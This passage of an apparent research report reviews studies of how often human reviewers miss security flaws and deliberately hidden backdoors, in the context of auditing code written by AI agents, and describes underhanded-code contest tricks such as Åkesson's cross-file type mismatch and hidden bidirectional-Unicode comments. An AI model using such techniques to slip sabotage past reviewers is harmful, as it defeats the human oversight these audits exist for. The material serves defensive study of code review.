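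Students' opinions of the code did not always match their performance. They found the sum program easier with a separate method, yet they took almost twice as long to read that version. In a survey of 58 other novices, 55 per cent preferred a separate method for the area of a square, where it had slowed readers down, and about 85 per cent preferred one for the factorial, where it had helped. Reviewers who find code clear may therefore be wrong about how easily they can work with it.

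In another experiment, 35 developers did ten comprehension tasks while wearing an EEG device, which records electrical activity in the brain. They used less mental effort on code divided into methods, but they spent more time on it and were no more likely to understand it correctly. Lower effort could matter in an audit that lasts for weeks, since tired readers presumably miss more. But the developers may have used less effort because they trusted the method names without checking the code, and measuring effort can't show whether they did.

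### Long code that repeats itself

One argument for shared helpers is that duplicated code takes more work to read. Jbara and Feitelson, in *How programmers read regular code*, tested a related idea with long functions that repeat the same pattern several times in a row, which they call regular code. They used two image-processing functions, each in a regular version and a shorter, irregular one. The regular versions had 53 and 46 lines, and the irregular ones 34 and 26. Eighteen students and two teaching staff each read one version and explained what it did.

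The longer versions were no harder to understand. For one function, readers of the two versions scored almost the same, 66.5 and 65.0 out of 100. For the other, readers of the regular version averaged 92 and readers of the irregular version 49, though each average comes from only five people. Reading times did not differ clearly. The results agree with an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which used the same functions on paper.

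The eye tracker showed how readers coped with the extra length. In the function with eight repeated segments, they spent 61 per cent of their time for those segments on the first three and 4 per cent on the last. Jbara and Feitelson found that an exponential curve described this decline best:

time on copy *x* = time on copy 1 × e^(−*b*(*x* − 1))

Here *b* is 0.253 for one function and 0.405 for the other, so readers spent about 22 per cent less time on each successive copy in the first and about 33 per cent less in the second. Their attention returned when the code after the repetitions did something new, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the drop.

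Spending less time on each repeat is efficient for getting the gist of a function but risky for checking that every copy is correct. If an auditor's reading time fell at the slower rate across the web shop's twelve copies of the staff check, the ninth would get about 13 per cent of the time spent on the first. The experiment weakens the claim that repetitive code is hard to understand, but supports the worry that people skim it. Jbara and Feitelson also cite research by Beller and colleagues, who found more errors in the last of a series of similar lines or statements.

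Clones in a real program may be worse for readers than regular code. Jbara and Feitelson warn against confusing the two, because the repeated segments in regular code are small and next to each other. A reader can compare them at a glance, but can't do that with copies in twelve different files. Clones that do the same job in different words are also hard to compare this way, because they share no visible pattern. Hermans and Aivaloglou, cited by da Costa and colleagues, gave 61 novices programs in Scratch, a visual language for beginners. Long blocks of code made the programs harder to understand, and duplicated code made them harder to change.

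The regular functions also cast some doubt on complexity measures that count every decision equally. The main function that Claude Opus 4.7 extended in SlopCodeBench scored very high, but people might find it easier to understand than the score suggests, because reading each pair of nearly identical branches would help them understand the next. They would probably also read the last pair less carefully than the first.

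### Flaws that depend on distant code

People looking for flaws also face delocalisation, which Dunsmore and colleagues found was a reason readers missed many of them. In the first experiment in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002), 41 students had up to two hours to find ten flaws in about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library system that the students had already built their own versions of.

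The students found between six and seven of the ten flaws on average. They needed information from outside the 200 lines to recognise some of the flaws, and no more than half of the students found each of these, with three exceptions. Two of the exceptions clashed with a diagram and with what the students knew about libraries, and the students could guess the third from reasonable assumptions about the method. Nobody found a flaw in which the program deleted items from a list while stepping through it.

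The experiment shows that people often miss a flaw when the evidence for it is elsewhere, even in a system they know well. It doesn't show that a less modular version would have been easier, because all the readers in a group worked on code with the same structure.

Dunsmore then tried a reading technique designed for such flaws. The reader starts with the classes (the usual modules in Java) and methods that depend least on other code. For each method, the reader follows every call to other code and writes a short description of what the method returns and what it changes. When a later method calls this one, the reader can consult the description instead of rereading the code. For the web shop's `remove_private_fields`, an auditor might write "returns the table without card numbers and changes nothing else". The auditor would then rely on their own description of the helper rather than on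 the name its author chose.

In the second experiment, 53 students looked for flaws in additions to a hotel booking system. Each student reviewed one addition without guidance, then a different one using the technique. In one addition, which had 13 flaws, students found 3.9 on average with the technique and 3.4 without it. In the other, which had 10, they found 3.4 with it and 3.0 without it. These differences could be due to chance. But three flaws depended on distant code, and no unguided student found any of them, while 12, 18 and 32 per cent of students using the technique found them, respectively.

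Readers using the technique did worse on a call that passed its inputs in the wrong order. Of these readers, 32 per cent noticed the error, compared with 75 per cent of unguided readers. They had already read the method being called, and Dunsmore suspects the technique discouraged them from looking back at it. Even a description written by the auditor is only useful if the auditor checks each call against it.

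Eight of the nine weakest unguided readers improved when they used the technique. The twelve strongest did no better with it, and four of them got notably worse. Dunsmore suggests the technique may help weaker readers and constrain stronger ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if the technique had no effect, because very bad or very good results on one test are usually partly due to luck. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone used the technique second.

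Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, compared written descriptions with two other techniques. One was a checklist, with questions such as whether each call passes the correct values in the correct order, and the other was tracing a user's action, such as cancelling a booking, through the code. Each group had 23 students looking for 14 flaws. The checklist group found an average of 7.3, the group writing descriptions 6.2 and the group tracing actions 5.7, but the differences were not statistically significant. A checklist takes little time and effort, so an audit team could reasonably start with one and save written descriptions for helpers that many features share.

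Missing code was hard to find with any of the techniques. In the hotel experiment, no more than 46 per cent of readers found any flaw of this kind. Readers can see a wrong line, but they can notice a missing one, such as a staff check left out as a backdoor, only if they know what the code is supposed to do. A checklist can help if it includes the right question.

### From predicting output to finding harm

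Feitelson, in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, distinguishes several levels of understanding. He puts predicting what a program prints below comprehension, because a reader can work through the instructions one at a time without knowing their purpose. Explaining what a function is for, or when it would fail, requires more understanding. He also warns that participants in experiments may take shortcuts and understand only as much as the task requires.

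An auditor can't take those shortcuts. A reader asked to predict the spreadsheet from the shop's export could answer correctly without noticing the `save_copy` line, and Da Costa and colleagues' students would have got full marks for an answer like this. The students never had to find extra behaviour inside a method with a plausible name, which is the case that most worries critics of abstraction.

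The methods in that experiment also had accurate names, which a saboteur has no reason to choose. Feitelson describes an experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich in which code that found the smallest of several numbers stored it under the name `max`. Participants had to fill in a missing comparison sign, and the only clue that contradicted the name was a large starting value. He criticises this design because a wrong answer could mean either that the participant misunderstood the program or that the name misled them. Audit researchers would still benefit from knowing how often names mislead people, and a similar experiment could measure this if some participants saw the same code with a neutral name.

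Most of the programs were also tiny. Da Costa and colleagues used programs of 6 to 18 lines. Feitelson notes that researchers in the 1980s treated a 250-line program as a complete system, but today that is closer to the size of a single class. Understanding a system also means knowing how its components interact and why its designers arranged them that way. Da Costa and colleagues expect larger differences in larger programs, but the direction is hard to predict. A good name helps the reader more when the method is long, but in a large program the method may be several files away from the code that calls it. Their students also read the code as an image, without the tools that let programmers jump from a call to the method.

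Experienced auditors may also read code differently from students. Crosby and colleagues (cited by da Costa and colleagues) found that experts use informative names and familiar patterns to decide where to look, while novices hardly do. Experts might therefore benefit more from accurate names, but lose more time or miss more flaws when a name is false. *How Developers Extract Functions* (2022) notes that the right length for a function may not be well defined, because it may depend on the developers who write and maintain the code. A team that wants its agents to write code its reviewers can check would learn more by testing those reviewers than by adopting a fixed limit on function length.

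## How many security flaws human reviewers find

In most code-reading experiments, people try to understand harmless code. Other researchers have counted how many security flaws people find in code that contains some, which is closer to what an auditor does. Reviewers miss many flaws, including some that are clearly visible in a short code change.

### Thirty developers and seven flaws

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities of three well-known types. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command from text a user typed, so the user can insert their own commands. In cross-site scripting, a site shows visitors text from someone else without disabling any code in it. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended.

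None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so an owner who hires the reviewer with the most findings may also get the most false alarms. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion, and not only in how well they tell bad code from good.

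Edmundson and colleagues warned that manual review could be expensive and impractical, because several people must review the same code to find a vulnerability. If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw (an assumed figure), three reviewers have a 66 per cent chance between them, and it takes nine to get above 95 per cent. Even this is optimistic, because a flaw that one reviewer finds hard to see is probably hard for the others too, and a saboteur would look for such flaws.

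### Caught and missed flaws in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines real code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where other developers must approve every change. It compares reviews in which reviewers caught a security flaw with those in which they missed one.

To find reviews that caught security flaws, the researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words, then closely examined the 1,337 comments that looked relevant. They counted a review only if the reviewer had raised a possible vulnerability, the researchers agreed, and the code's author had acknowledged or fixed it. This left 516 reviews. To find reviews that missed security flaws, they started with 239 flaws that developers had discovered and fixed later. They traced each one through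 the project's history to the changes that had introduced it, which led them to 374 reviews.

The 516 flaws that reviewers caught and the 374 they missed come from separate searches, so the relative sizes of the two groups depend partly on how much each search turned up. The counts therefore don't show that reviewers catch 58 per cent of flaws. They also leave out flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Research on code review often has this limitation because it tends to focus on known vulnerabilities, as Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*. The comparison can still show how the caught flaws differ from the missed ones, and they differ a great deal.

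| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught in this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, such as of the space some data needs | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Data or files exposed to the wrong parties | 15 | 35 | 30% |
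| Missing or faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Missing or faulty checks on input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |
| Failure to check that data is genuine | 0 | 13 | 0% |

Paul and colleagues think the main difference is how much code a reader needs to understand. A dangerous function is visible on a single line. A reader may need to know about code far from the line in question to notice that a program uses memory after releasing it. Access control also depends on wider context, because the reader has to work out who can reach the code. They class flaws in input checks separately, as hard to notice without running the program.

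Many of the missed flaws therefore resemble the delocalised flaws that Dunsmore's students struggled with. The web shop's most likely backdoors are also of these types. An export that doesn't check whether the user is staff is an access-control flaw, and a customer list saved in a folder that another module publishes exposes data to the wrong parties.

The amount of context doesn't fully explain which flaws reviewers catch. They caught most of the sample's mistakes in coordinating simultaneous tasks, although these can be hard to reason about. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers know this subject well, so expertise may make up for some of the difficulty.

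The way the flaws were collected may also exaggerate the contrast. A reviewer can object to a dangerous function on sight, even where it would do no harm. If the reviewer lets the function through and it never causes trouble, nobody reports a security bug, so it isn't counted as a miss. The true catch rate for dangerous functions may well be below 100 per cent.

### Changes that touch many directories

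Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model that uses facts about a code change and its reviewers to estimate whether they caught the flaw. Given a randomly chosen caught flaw and a randomly chosen missed one, the model would rate the caught one as more likely to be caught about 91 per cent of the time. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders of source files) that the change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss the flaw when that number was higher.

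The odds of catching a flaw are the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it. In the model, these odds were multiplied by 0.76 for each additional directory. If a reviewer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a flaw in a change to one directory, the odds would be 1. If the same change touched two directories, the odds would be 0.76 and the chance about 43 per cent. With five directories, the odds would be 0.76⁴, or about 0.33, and the chance 25 per cent. This example is simplified, because in the model the effect of an extra directory could vary with the number the change already touched.

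Programmers often give each module its own directory, so the result bears on modular code, but both sides can use it. Supporters of Parnas's approach, which hides each design decision in one module, could say that a change to six directories is a sign of badly chosen module boundaries. Critics could reply that the change involves six directories only because programmers divided the code that way.

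The web shop shows why the number of directories a change touches is an imperfect guide. If twelve features each have their own copy of the list of private fields, changing the list may touch twelve directories. With a shared helper it touches one, which looks better by this measure. But the one-line edit that sent dates of birth to the newsletter also touched only one directory. The measure counts only directories where somebody edited code, so it leaves out the newsletter, even though the edit changed what the newsletter received.

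The study also cannot show that spreading a change over more directories causes reviewers to miss flaws. Changes that touch more directories also tend to touch more files and more lines, and the three counts were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues kept only the number of directories in the model. The 0.76 could therefore be mostly an effect of size, which would fit with Baum and colleagues' finding that reviewers catch a smaller share of flaws in larger changes. The model also doesn't include the type of flaw, and changes that span more directories may contain more of the types that are hard to see. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the same flaw into two layouts of the same program and randomly assign reviewers to one of them.

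The odds that reviewers caught a security flaw were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers look harder at code that has already gone wrong. Other predictors are more useful for choosing reviewers. Reviewers did better on files for which they had done a large share of the earlier reviews, but those who had done more reviews in the project overall were more likely to miss a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that these people may be tired of reviewing or have less time for each change, or that finding security flaws takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach.

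The number of reviewers made no clear difference, so adding more reviewers may not be a good way to catch flaws. Unexpectedly, reviewers were slightly more likely to catch flaws in more complex files. This gives some reason to doubt that flaws are especially hard to find in the complicated functions AI agents tend to write, although people wrote the code in this study.

The tone of a review may also indicate its quality. Paul and colleagues cite research by Munaiah and colleagues on the wording of reviews in the related Chromium project. Discussions in reviews that missed a vulnerability tended to express more sentiment and be less inquisitive. A friendly exchange with no questions may be a warning sign, although a simple, harmless change could easily produce one too.

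### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researchers choose which flaw to put in the code each reviewer gets. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a Java change of about 140 lines to review. Most participants were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change added a feature for managing employees' holidays, and the instructions did not mention security.

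The researchers planted one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random for each participant. One was an SQL injection. The other was in a function that lets employees buy extra days off. The function accepted a negative number of days, in which case the program would credit the employee instead of charging them. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and a reader could spot either one from the changed lines alone.

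Of the 80 people who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 (65 per cent) found it. Of the 66 who reviewed code that accepted negative numbers, 14 (21 per cent) noticed the flaw. The paper describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds. The probability of finding it was about three times as high.

The researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people then found the SQL injection and 7 more found the negative-number flaw. The other 60 of the 146 participants (41 per cent) still found no vulnerability, although they knew the 140 lines contained one. Eight people who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken another bug for it. The researchers had planted that bug, an ordinary mistake in handling an unusual case,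 to check that people were taking the task seriously.

Abstraction can't have caused these misses, because reviewers had the flawed code on screen. This makes it less likely that reviewers would find most flaws if programmers stopped hiding code behind names. SQL injection has a recognisable pattern, and participants who found it often said that it was common or that they had seen it before. The negative-number flaw looks like ordinary arithmetic, and a reader notices it only by asking what happens with an unusual input. A saboteur would presumably prefer a flaw without a textbook pattern.

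The flaws in the experiment were also easier to find than sabotage in one respect, because the researchers based them on examples from a public catalogue of weaknesses and did not try to disguise them. But the participants did not know the code and had nothing at stake. Braz and colleagues accept that people may pay more attention when they review their own projects.

People who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better, as did those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Years of professional experience made no clear difference. In the Chromium OS result, by contrast, people who had done more reviews missed more. The results may differ because a long record of reviews in one busy project reflects a heavy workload, whereas regular reviewing in general keeps people in practice.

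### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Some participants said they had missed the flaw because they were looking for other things. The same research group tested this explanation in a second experiment (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022, *Less is More*), in which 150 people reviewed a 160-line Java change that registered new users on a website. The change had two vulnerabilities. After a database error, the program wrote private details about the user into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

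The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. They gave one group no instructions about security and told the other three to look for security problems. One of these three also received a checklist of 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the change, as in a real checklist. Another received a checklist with only the seven relevant questions. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

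| Instructions | People | Found the leak into the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Without the instruction, only one of 33 people noticed the leak into the log, and that person worked at a bank whose staff received warning emails about this kind of mistake. With the instruction, nearly half noticed it. Adopting this measure takes little effort, since a team only has to add a sentence to its review guidelines. The effect may fade if reviewers see the same sentence on every pull request and stop paying attention to it.

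The checklists made no clear difference, even though the shorter one nearly revealed the answer. Many people who missed the weak password protection said they lacked the knowledge. Asking whether the method is secure doesn't help a reader who believes it is. A few participants also read the checklist only after the review, or ignored it. Braz and colleagues recommend starting with the plain instruction, though they don't conclude that checklists are useless.

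These results cover only whether people found two particular flaws. The instruction may also have led them to flag more harmless code, which is plausible because the developers in Edmundson and colleagues' study who reported more true vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. For a team that handles hundreds of changes a week, many extra false alarms could cancel out the instruction's benefit.

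The gap between the groups suggests that auditors should do better than everyday reviewers on the same code. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request also has to check whether the feature works and whether the code is tidy, so they are more like the group with no instructions. An auditor knows from the start that the purpose is to find unwanted behaviour. Even so, nearly half of the instructed participants missed each flaw on average.

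One participant who had been told to look for security problems still missed the weak password protection, explaining, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software." The participant saw the weak method's name and assumed that code elsewhere would make up for it, which is the kind of mistake critics of abstraction fear.

### Assuming that somebody else has checked

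This kind of assumption seems common. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Braz and Bacchelli interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 people who review code. Seven of the ten interviewees assumed another team or another part of the software took care of security. A front-end developer, who works on what users see, thought security mattered more in the back end, where the data is. Another interviewee spent about three seconds on security because most of the code was for internal use.

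One of the ten interviewees explained, "I am supposing that another part of the system already dealt with it". This interviewee was the only one with a background in security, so training alone may not stop reviewers from making this assumption.

The assumption is often reasonable, because in a well-divided program one module should check who the user is and the others shouldn't have to repeat the check. But if the reviewers of each module believe the check is in another one, they may all approve their own parts in good faith even though the program has no check at all. A saboteur could leave a check out and rely on reviewers to assume it is elsewhere.

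A team can guard against missed checks by recording which module is responsible for each check and having somebody confirm that the module does it. This is easier with a shared helper than with copied code. A team that splits its program into modules without assigning responsibility for the checks may be worse off than one that uses no modules.

In the survey, Braz and Bacchelli first asked people which issues they focus on when they review code. Only 9 of the 182 mentioned security. Later, after questions about vulnerabilities, 111 said they always consider it. The first answer is probably closer to what they do, given how few uninstructed participants found the flaws in the experiment, although people may have left security out because it seemed too obvious to mention.

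Forty-four people mentioned a lack of knowledge or training when they described what makes security hard to judge. Nine mentioned a lack of knowledge about the codebase, including how its components interact. One explained that a review gives only a limited view of an application, while understanding a security flaw may require seeing how code interacts across all of it. The web shop's export and its photograph publisher are an example of this.

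Eight people named third-party libraries, whose code is usually outside the diff and sometimes outside the team's files. One pointed out that a library can have a vulnerability that isn't visible in the top layer. Reading more carefully does little to help with this, so reviewers need another way to decide which libraries to trust.

These numbers are small and come from open questions, so they reflect what came to mind for respondents rather than how often each problem led someone to miss a flaw. But they are consistent with the Chromium OS results, in which flaws that depended on a wider context were among those reviewers missed most.

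Security experts could fill some of these gaps, but they never see most changes. About 47 per cent of respondents worked for a company or project with a dedicated security team, yet only 12 per cent had their changes reviewed by security experts. One interviewee said that his company didn't have enough experts to check every change, and that it made more sense to show them a prototype. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it misses anything added after the prototype.

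### Twice as many pull requests

All of these people had time to read, and most were reviewing code that other people wrote by hand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to review when AI sped up the writing at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the pull requests each merged per month within a year.

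The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none. The added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers hadn't met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

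Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. If a reviewer's hours stayed the same, each pull request would get about half as much time, and each line even less. In the Chromium OS study, longer reviews caught more flaws, and people who had already done many reviews caught fewer. Both findings suggest that the company's reviewers would miss more, but He and colleagues did not measure how many security flaws the reviewers found.

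Within months of the announcement, the company's automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. They may have stopped reading closely, or an automated reviewer may have already made the useful comments, since such tools wrote about half of all comments in the data. In Chen and Stratton's records from 718 firms, by contrast, comments and requests for revision increased after firms adopted agents. One company's experience is therefore not a safe guide to the rest, especially as this company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use.

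Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. This is good evidence that the company wasn't shipping large amounts of broken code. It is much weaker evidence about security, as with the known regressions in Bun, because developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem.

Most of the extra pull requests were in repositories (separately stored projects) created since 2022, and very few were in the company's oldest code. Over the period, the number of repositories grew from about 500 to more than 1,000, and the code grew from 4 million to 6.5 million lines. In Chromium OS, reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before, but nobody has had time to build that familiarity with a new repository.

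## What underhanded-code contests show about readable code

Unlike the flaws in almost all of these studies, those in underhanded-code contests are disguised on purpose. Entrants write a short, clear program that appears to do a simple job but secretly does something else, and judges read it to see whether it would fool them. The best entries show that a harmful flaw can fit into a page or two of tidy code. Programmers have also used the collected entries to help work out which of these flaws a tool could find.

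### How the contests work

Daniel Horn launched the earliest of these contests, Obfuscated V, shortly before the 2004 US presidential election. Horn (2004) explained in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* that scandals about electronic voting had given him the idea. Entrants wrote a vote-counting program that favoured one candidate, either always or only on election day. Under the rules in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004), a program of the second kind had to count correctly on 1 November. On election day, 2 November, the judges picked the program that looked most correct, and it won if it then miscounted.

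Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, ran the Underhanded C Contest from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. Other people set up similar contests for cryptography, JavaScript and Solidity. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money.

Craver's scoring rules changed little over the years. Entries earned more points if they were short and readable, and if the flaw could pass for an honest mistake once somebody found it. The code also had to look innocent in an editor with syntax highlighting. Entrants explained the trick in a separate file so the judges could first read the code without help. Four of the entries praised in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009), including the winner, were 71 to 99 lines long.

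The Underhanded Solidity Contest rewarded brevity because its organisers assumed that hiding a vulnerability is much easier in complex and poorly written code (Heintel, 2020, *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!*). The winners therefore show that people can hide a flaw in readable code, but they are no evidence that readable code hides flaws better than messy code.

The organisers wanted to make programmers aware of such tricks. The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* denies that the contest is an argument against open-source software and concludes that "we need more code review, not less".

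### The 2015 winner

Craver set the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. In its scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead is real. Neither country will let them see the radiation scans, which would reveal how its weapons are built. Instead, a program compares each scan with a reference scan and outputs only yes or no. Entrants had to write a version of this program that normally worked but that the inspected country could trick into accepting a fake.

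Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, chose Linus Åkesson's program as the winner from more than 40 submissions. The program has 66 lines in three files, and Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, invites readers to look for the flaw. One file is a header, a list of definitions for other files to include. It defines a number type that takes up 8 bytes. The main file includes the header, but the file that calculates how similar two scans are does not. That file uses the same type name but gets its definition from C's standard library, where it usually means a 4-byte number. The main file then passes a list of 8-byte numbers to a function that reads them as 4-byte numbers.

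Suppose a scan has 1,000 values of 8 bytes each. The function reads 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it stops after 4,000 bytes and misses the last 500 values. It also misreads the first 500 in a way that flattens the differences between them. Åkesson describes the effect as roughly an eighth root, so a value 100 times as large as another comes out less than twice as large. The country can remove most of the nuclear material and add another radioactive substance whose signal falls in the half that the function doesn't read.

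An auditor who read the main file with its header would find nothing wrong, and neither would one who read the other file with the standard library's definitions. Like the web shop's export and its photograph publisher, the two parts do harm only in combination. To find the flaw, an auditor has to check whether a name used in both files has the same definition in each, and neither file gives much reason to check. Craver admired the fact that a reader who misses the mismatch will see nothing else even slightly suspicious in the code.

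Critics of abstraction can fairly cite this case, because the trick depends on the division into files. In a single file, the two definitions would have clashed and the program would not have compiled. Supporters of enforced boundaries can also cite it, because C let the two files disagree about the interface between them. A C compiler normally handles one file at a time, and nothing forces both files to include the same header. In a forum thread called *Type safety could prevent nuclear war*, a programmer argues that the compiler, or the linker that joins the compiled files, should be able to detect the conflict and refuse to continue. With that check, reviewers could read each file separately without this particular risk.

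Ordinary tests could easily have missed the flaw. Åkesson generated 1,000 fake materials, each with only a tenth of the genuine substance, and the detector rejected a large proportion of them. A tester who tried a few random fakes might have seen it reject them all. A better test would have replaced the second half of a genuine scan with very different data, since the detector would probably still have reported a match. Running the program on several kinds of computer would also have helped, because it breaks on 32-bit PCs with Linux.

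### Five countermeasures

David Wheeler's *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research nonprofit, examines how many of these tricks a few simple rules would expose. Wheeler, who also developed diverse double-compiling, had entered the Obfuscated V contest. He noticed that many underhanded programs, like a 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel, relied on a small number of mistakes that programmers also make by accident. Tools that catch these mistakes might therefore also catch deliberate versions of them.

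He started with the 41 published Obfuscated V entries and dropped one because it counted votes correctly. In four cases, including that one, the contest's explanation of the trick was wrong, misleading or referred to code that wasn't there. He points out that a flaw can be hard to find even for someone who knows the code is malicious and has a hint about how it works.

He then considered five countermeasures:

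- **Compiler warnings.** The programmer switches on a long list of warnings about doubtful code.
- **Limits on macros.** C's macros replace one piece of text with another before the compiler reads the program. Programmers may use them only where nothing else will do, and under strict rules.
- **A ban on look-alike names.** Nobody may use a small L or a capital O as a name, because they resemble the digits 1 and 0.
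- **A memory checker.** While the program runs, this tool detects any attempt to read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data.
- **A rule for comments.** Developers use editors that show comments in a different colour, and a tool reformats the files so that no code can follow a comment on the same line.

The table shows how many entries each measure would have exposed, based on Wheeler's results for each entry. Some entries are counted under two measures, so the middle column adds up to more than 30.

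| Countermeasure | Entries exposed (of 40) | Exposed by this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | 15 | 7 |
| Limits on macros | 9 | 5 |
| Ban on look-alike names | 8 | 6 |
| Memory checker | 5 | 2 |
| Rule for comments | 2 | 1 |
| At least one of the five | 30 | – |

Wheeler judged that 25 of the 40 entries would not look suspicious to an experienced programmer, and these measures exposed 21 of those 25. Compiler warnings alone exposed the highest-scoring entries in both of the contest's categories.

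Of the ten entries that escaped, Wheeler thought six would make a human reviewer suspicious, for instance because they repeated code for no clear reason. Another escaped because of a bug in the compiler's warning about misleading indentation, which he reported. The last three were neither suspicious nor detectable with these measures. One of them checks for the same lowercase letter twice instead of checking for its lowercase and uppercase forms. He thinks additional compiler warnings could catch all three.

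Wheeler chose the measures after studying the entries, as he acknowledges, so they would probably achieve less than 75 per cent on a fresh set. He ran the compiler on every entry, but inferred the memory checker's results from how it works. The compiler was many years newer than the contest, so the entrants couldn't have tested their tricks against its warnings. A saboteur today can check a change against the same warnings before submitting it. Wheeler suggests that defenders keep the details of some countermeasures private for this reason.

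The compiler also flagged unrelated mistakes in many of the entries, and Wheeler did not count those warnings as successes. In a real project, a reviewer who gets fifty warnings about harmless mistakes may overlook the one that matters, so a team has to clear the harmless ones first.

Even so, such rules have an advantage over careful reading, because a team can apply most of them automatically to every file. A compiler checks every module equally thoroughly, including the dull ones a reviewer would skip. Warnings of this kind would probably not have exposed Åkesson's program, though, because each of his files is correct by itself.

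Wheeler adds that good tests could expose all 31 entries that miscount regardless of the date. The other nine are meant to count correctly until election day, so they are harder to catch with tests.

### Flaws that need a specialist

Many winners of the cryptography contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, instead exploited highly technical weaknesses in the methods they implemented. Neither a compiler nor a reviewer without the right training can detect that an encryption method is weak. Wheeler did not examine these entries in detail, but he concludes that specialists have to review such code in depth. He expects simple countermeasures to help indirectly, because reviewers who no longer have to watch for look-alike letters can spend their time on what the software does.

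This gives owners a reason to keep cryptographic code in a few separate modules. The web shop can't afford to have a cryptographer read the whole program, but it might pay one to read the module that encrypts card numbers. The cryptographer would also need to see how the rest of the program uses that module, because people can misuse a sound module.

A fifth-place entry in a later Solidity contest relied on this kind of misuse. It called a signature-checking function from a widely trusted library. When a signature was invalid, the function returned a blank address instead of stopping the program, and the entry's code did not handle that case. According to the judge's comments in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020), a reader would have to analyse both the calling code and the library function to see the problem.

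### How Solidity's developers used the entries

Solidity's developers have used the contests to look for faults in the language. Wheeler reports that many entries in the first contest, in 2017, reused the name of something built into the language, so that a familiar word no longer had its usual meaning. The developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest and extended them further afterwards. Another common trick was to get money into a contract without triggering its bookkeeping, which the developers said was hard to prevent by changing the language.

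The 2020 contest led to a quick fix. The winning contract let its owner propose an upgrade that was supposed to take effect a month later. The entrant had added invisible characters to a comment to reverse the direction of text. Writers use these characters when they mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. Here, they made the code appear on the screen in a different order from the one the compiler followed, so the program swapped the day and the month and upgraded too early. One of the judges, who helped lead Solidity's development, remarked in the results that the language could prevent this.

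Thirteen days after the results, Solidity (2020) released a version that rejects such comments, naming the contest's winner as the reason. GitHub began warning readers about the same kind of character in October 2021 (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021). Until then, a reviewer could have read every line of a change containing these characters on the site without seeing the code as the compiler would process it. Rearranging the modules would not have helped, but a small change to the compiler removed the problem from every Solidity program built with the new version.

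The 2022 winner was a digital currency exchange. Any increase in the administrator's fee was supposed to take effect only after seven days, so that customers had time to withdraw their money, but the administrator could raise the fee immediately and take everything. The code lists the two steps of a fee change in a safe order, but in one unusual situation Solidity carries them out in reverse. The language's documentation mentions this behaviour, but few programmers think about it.

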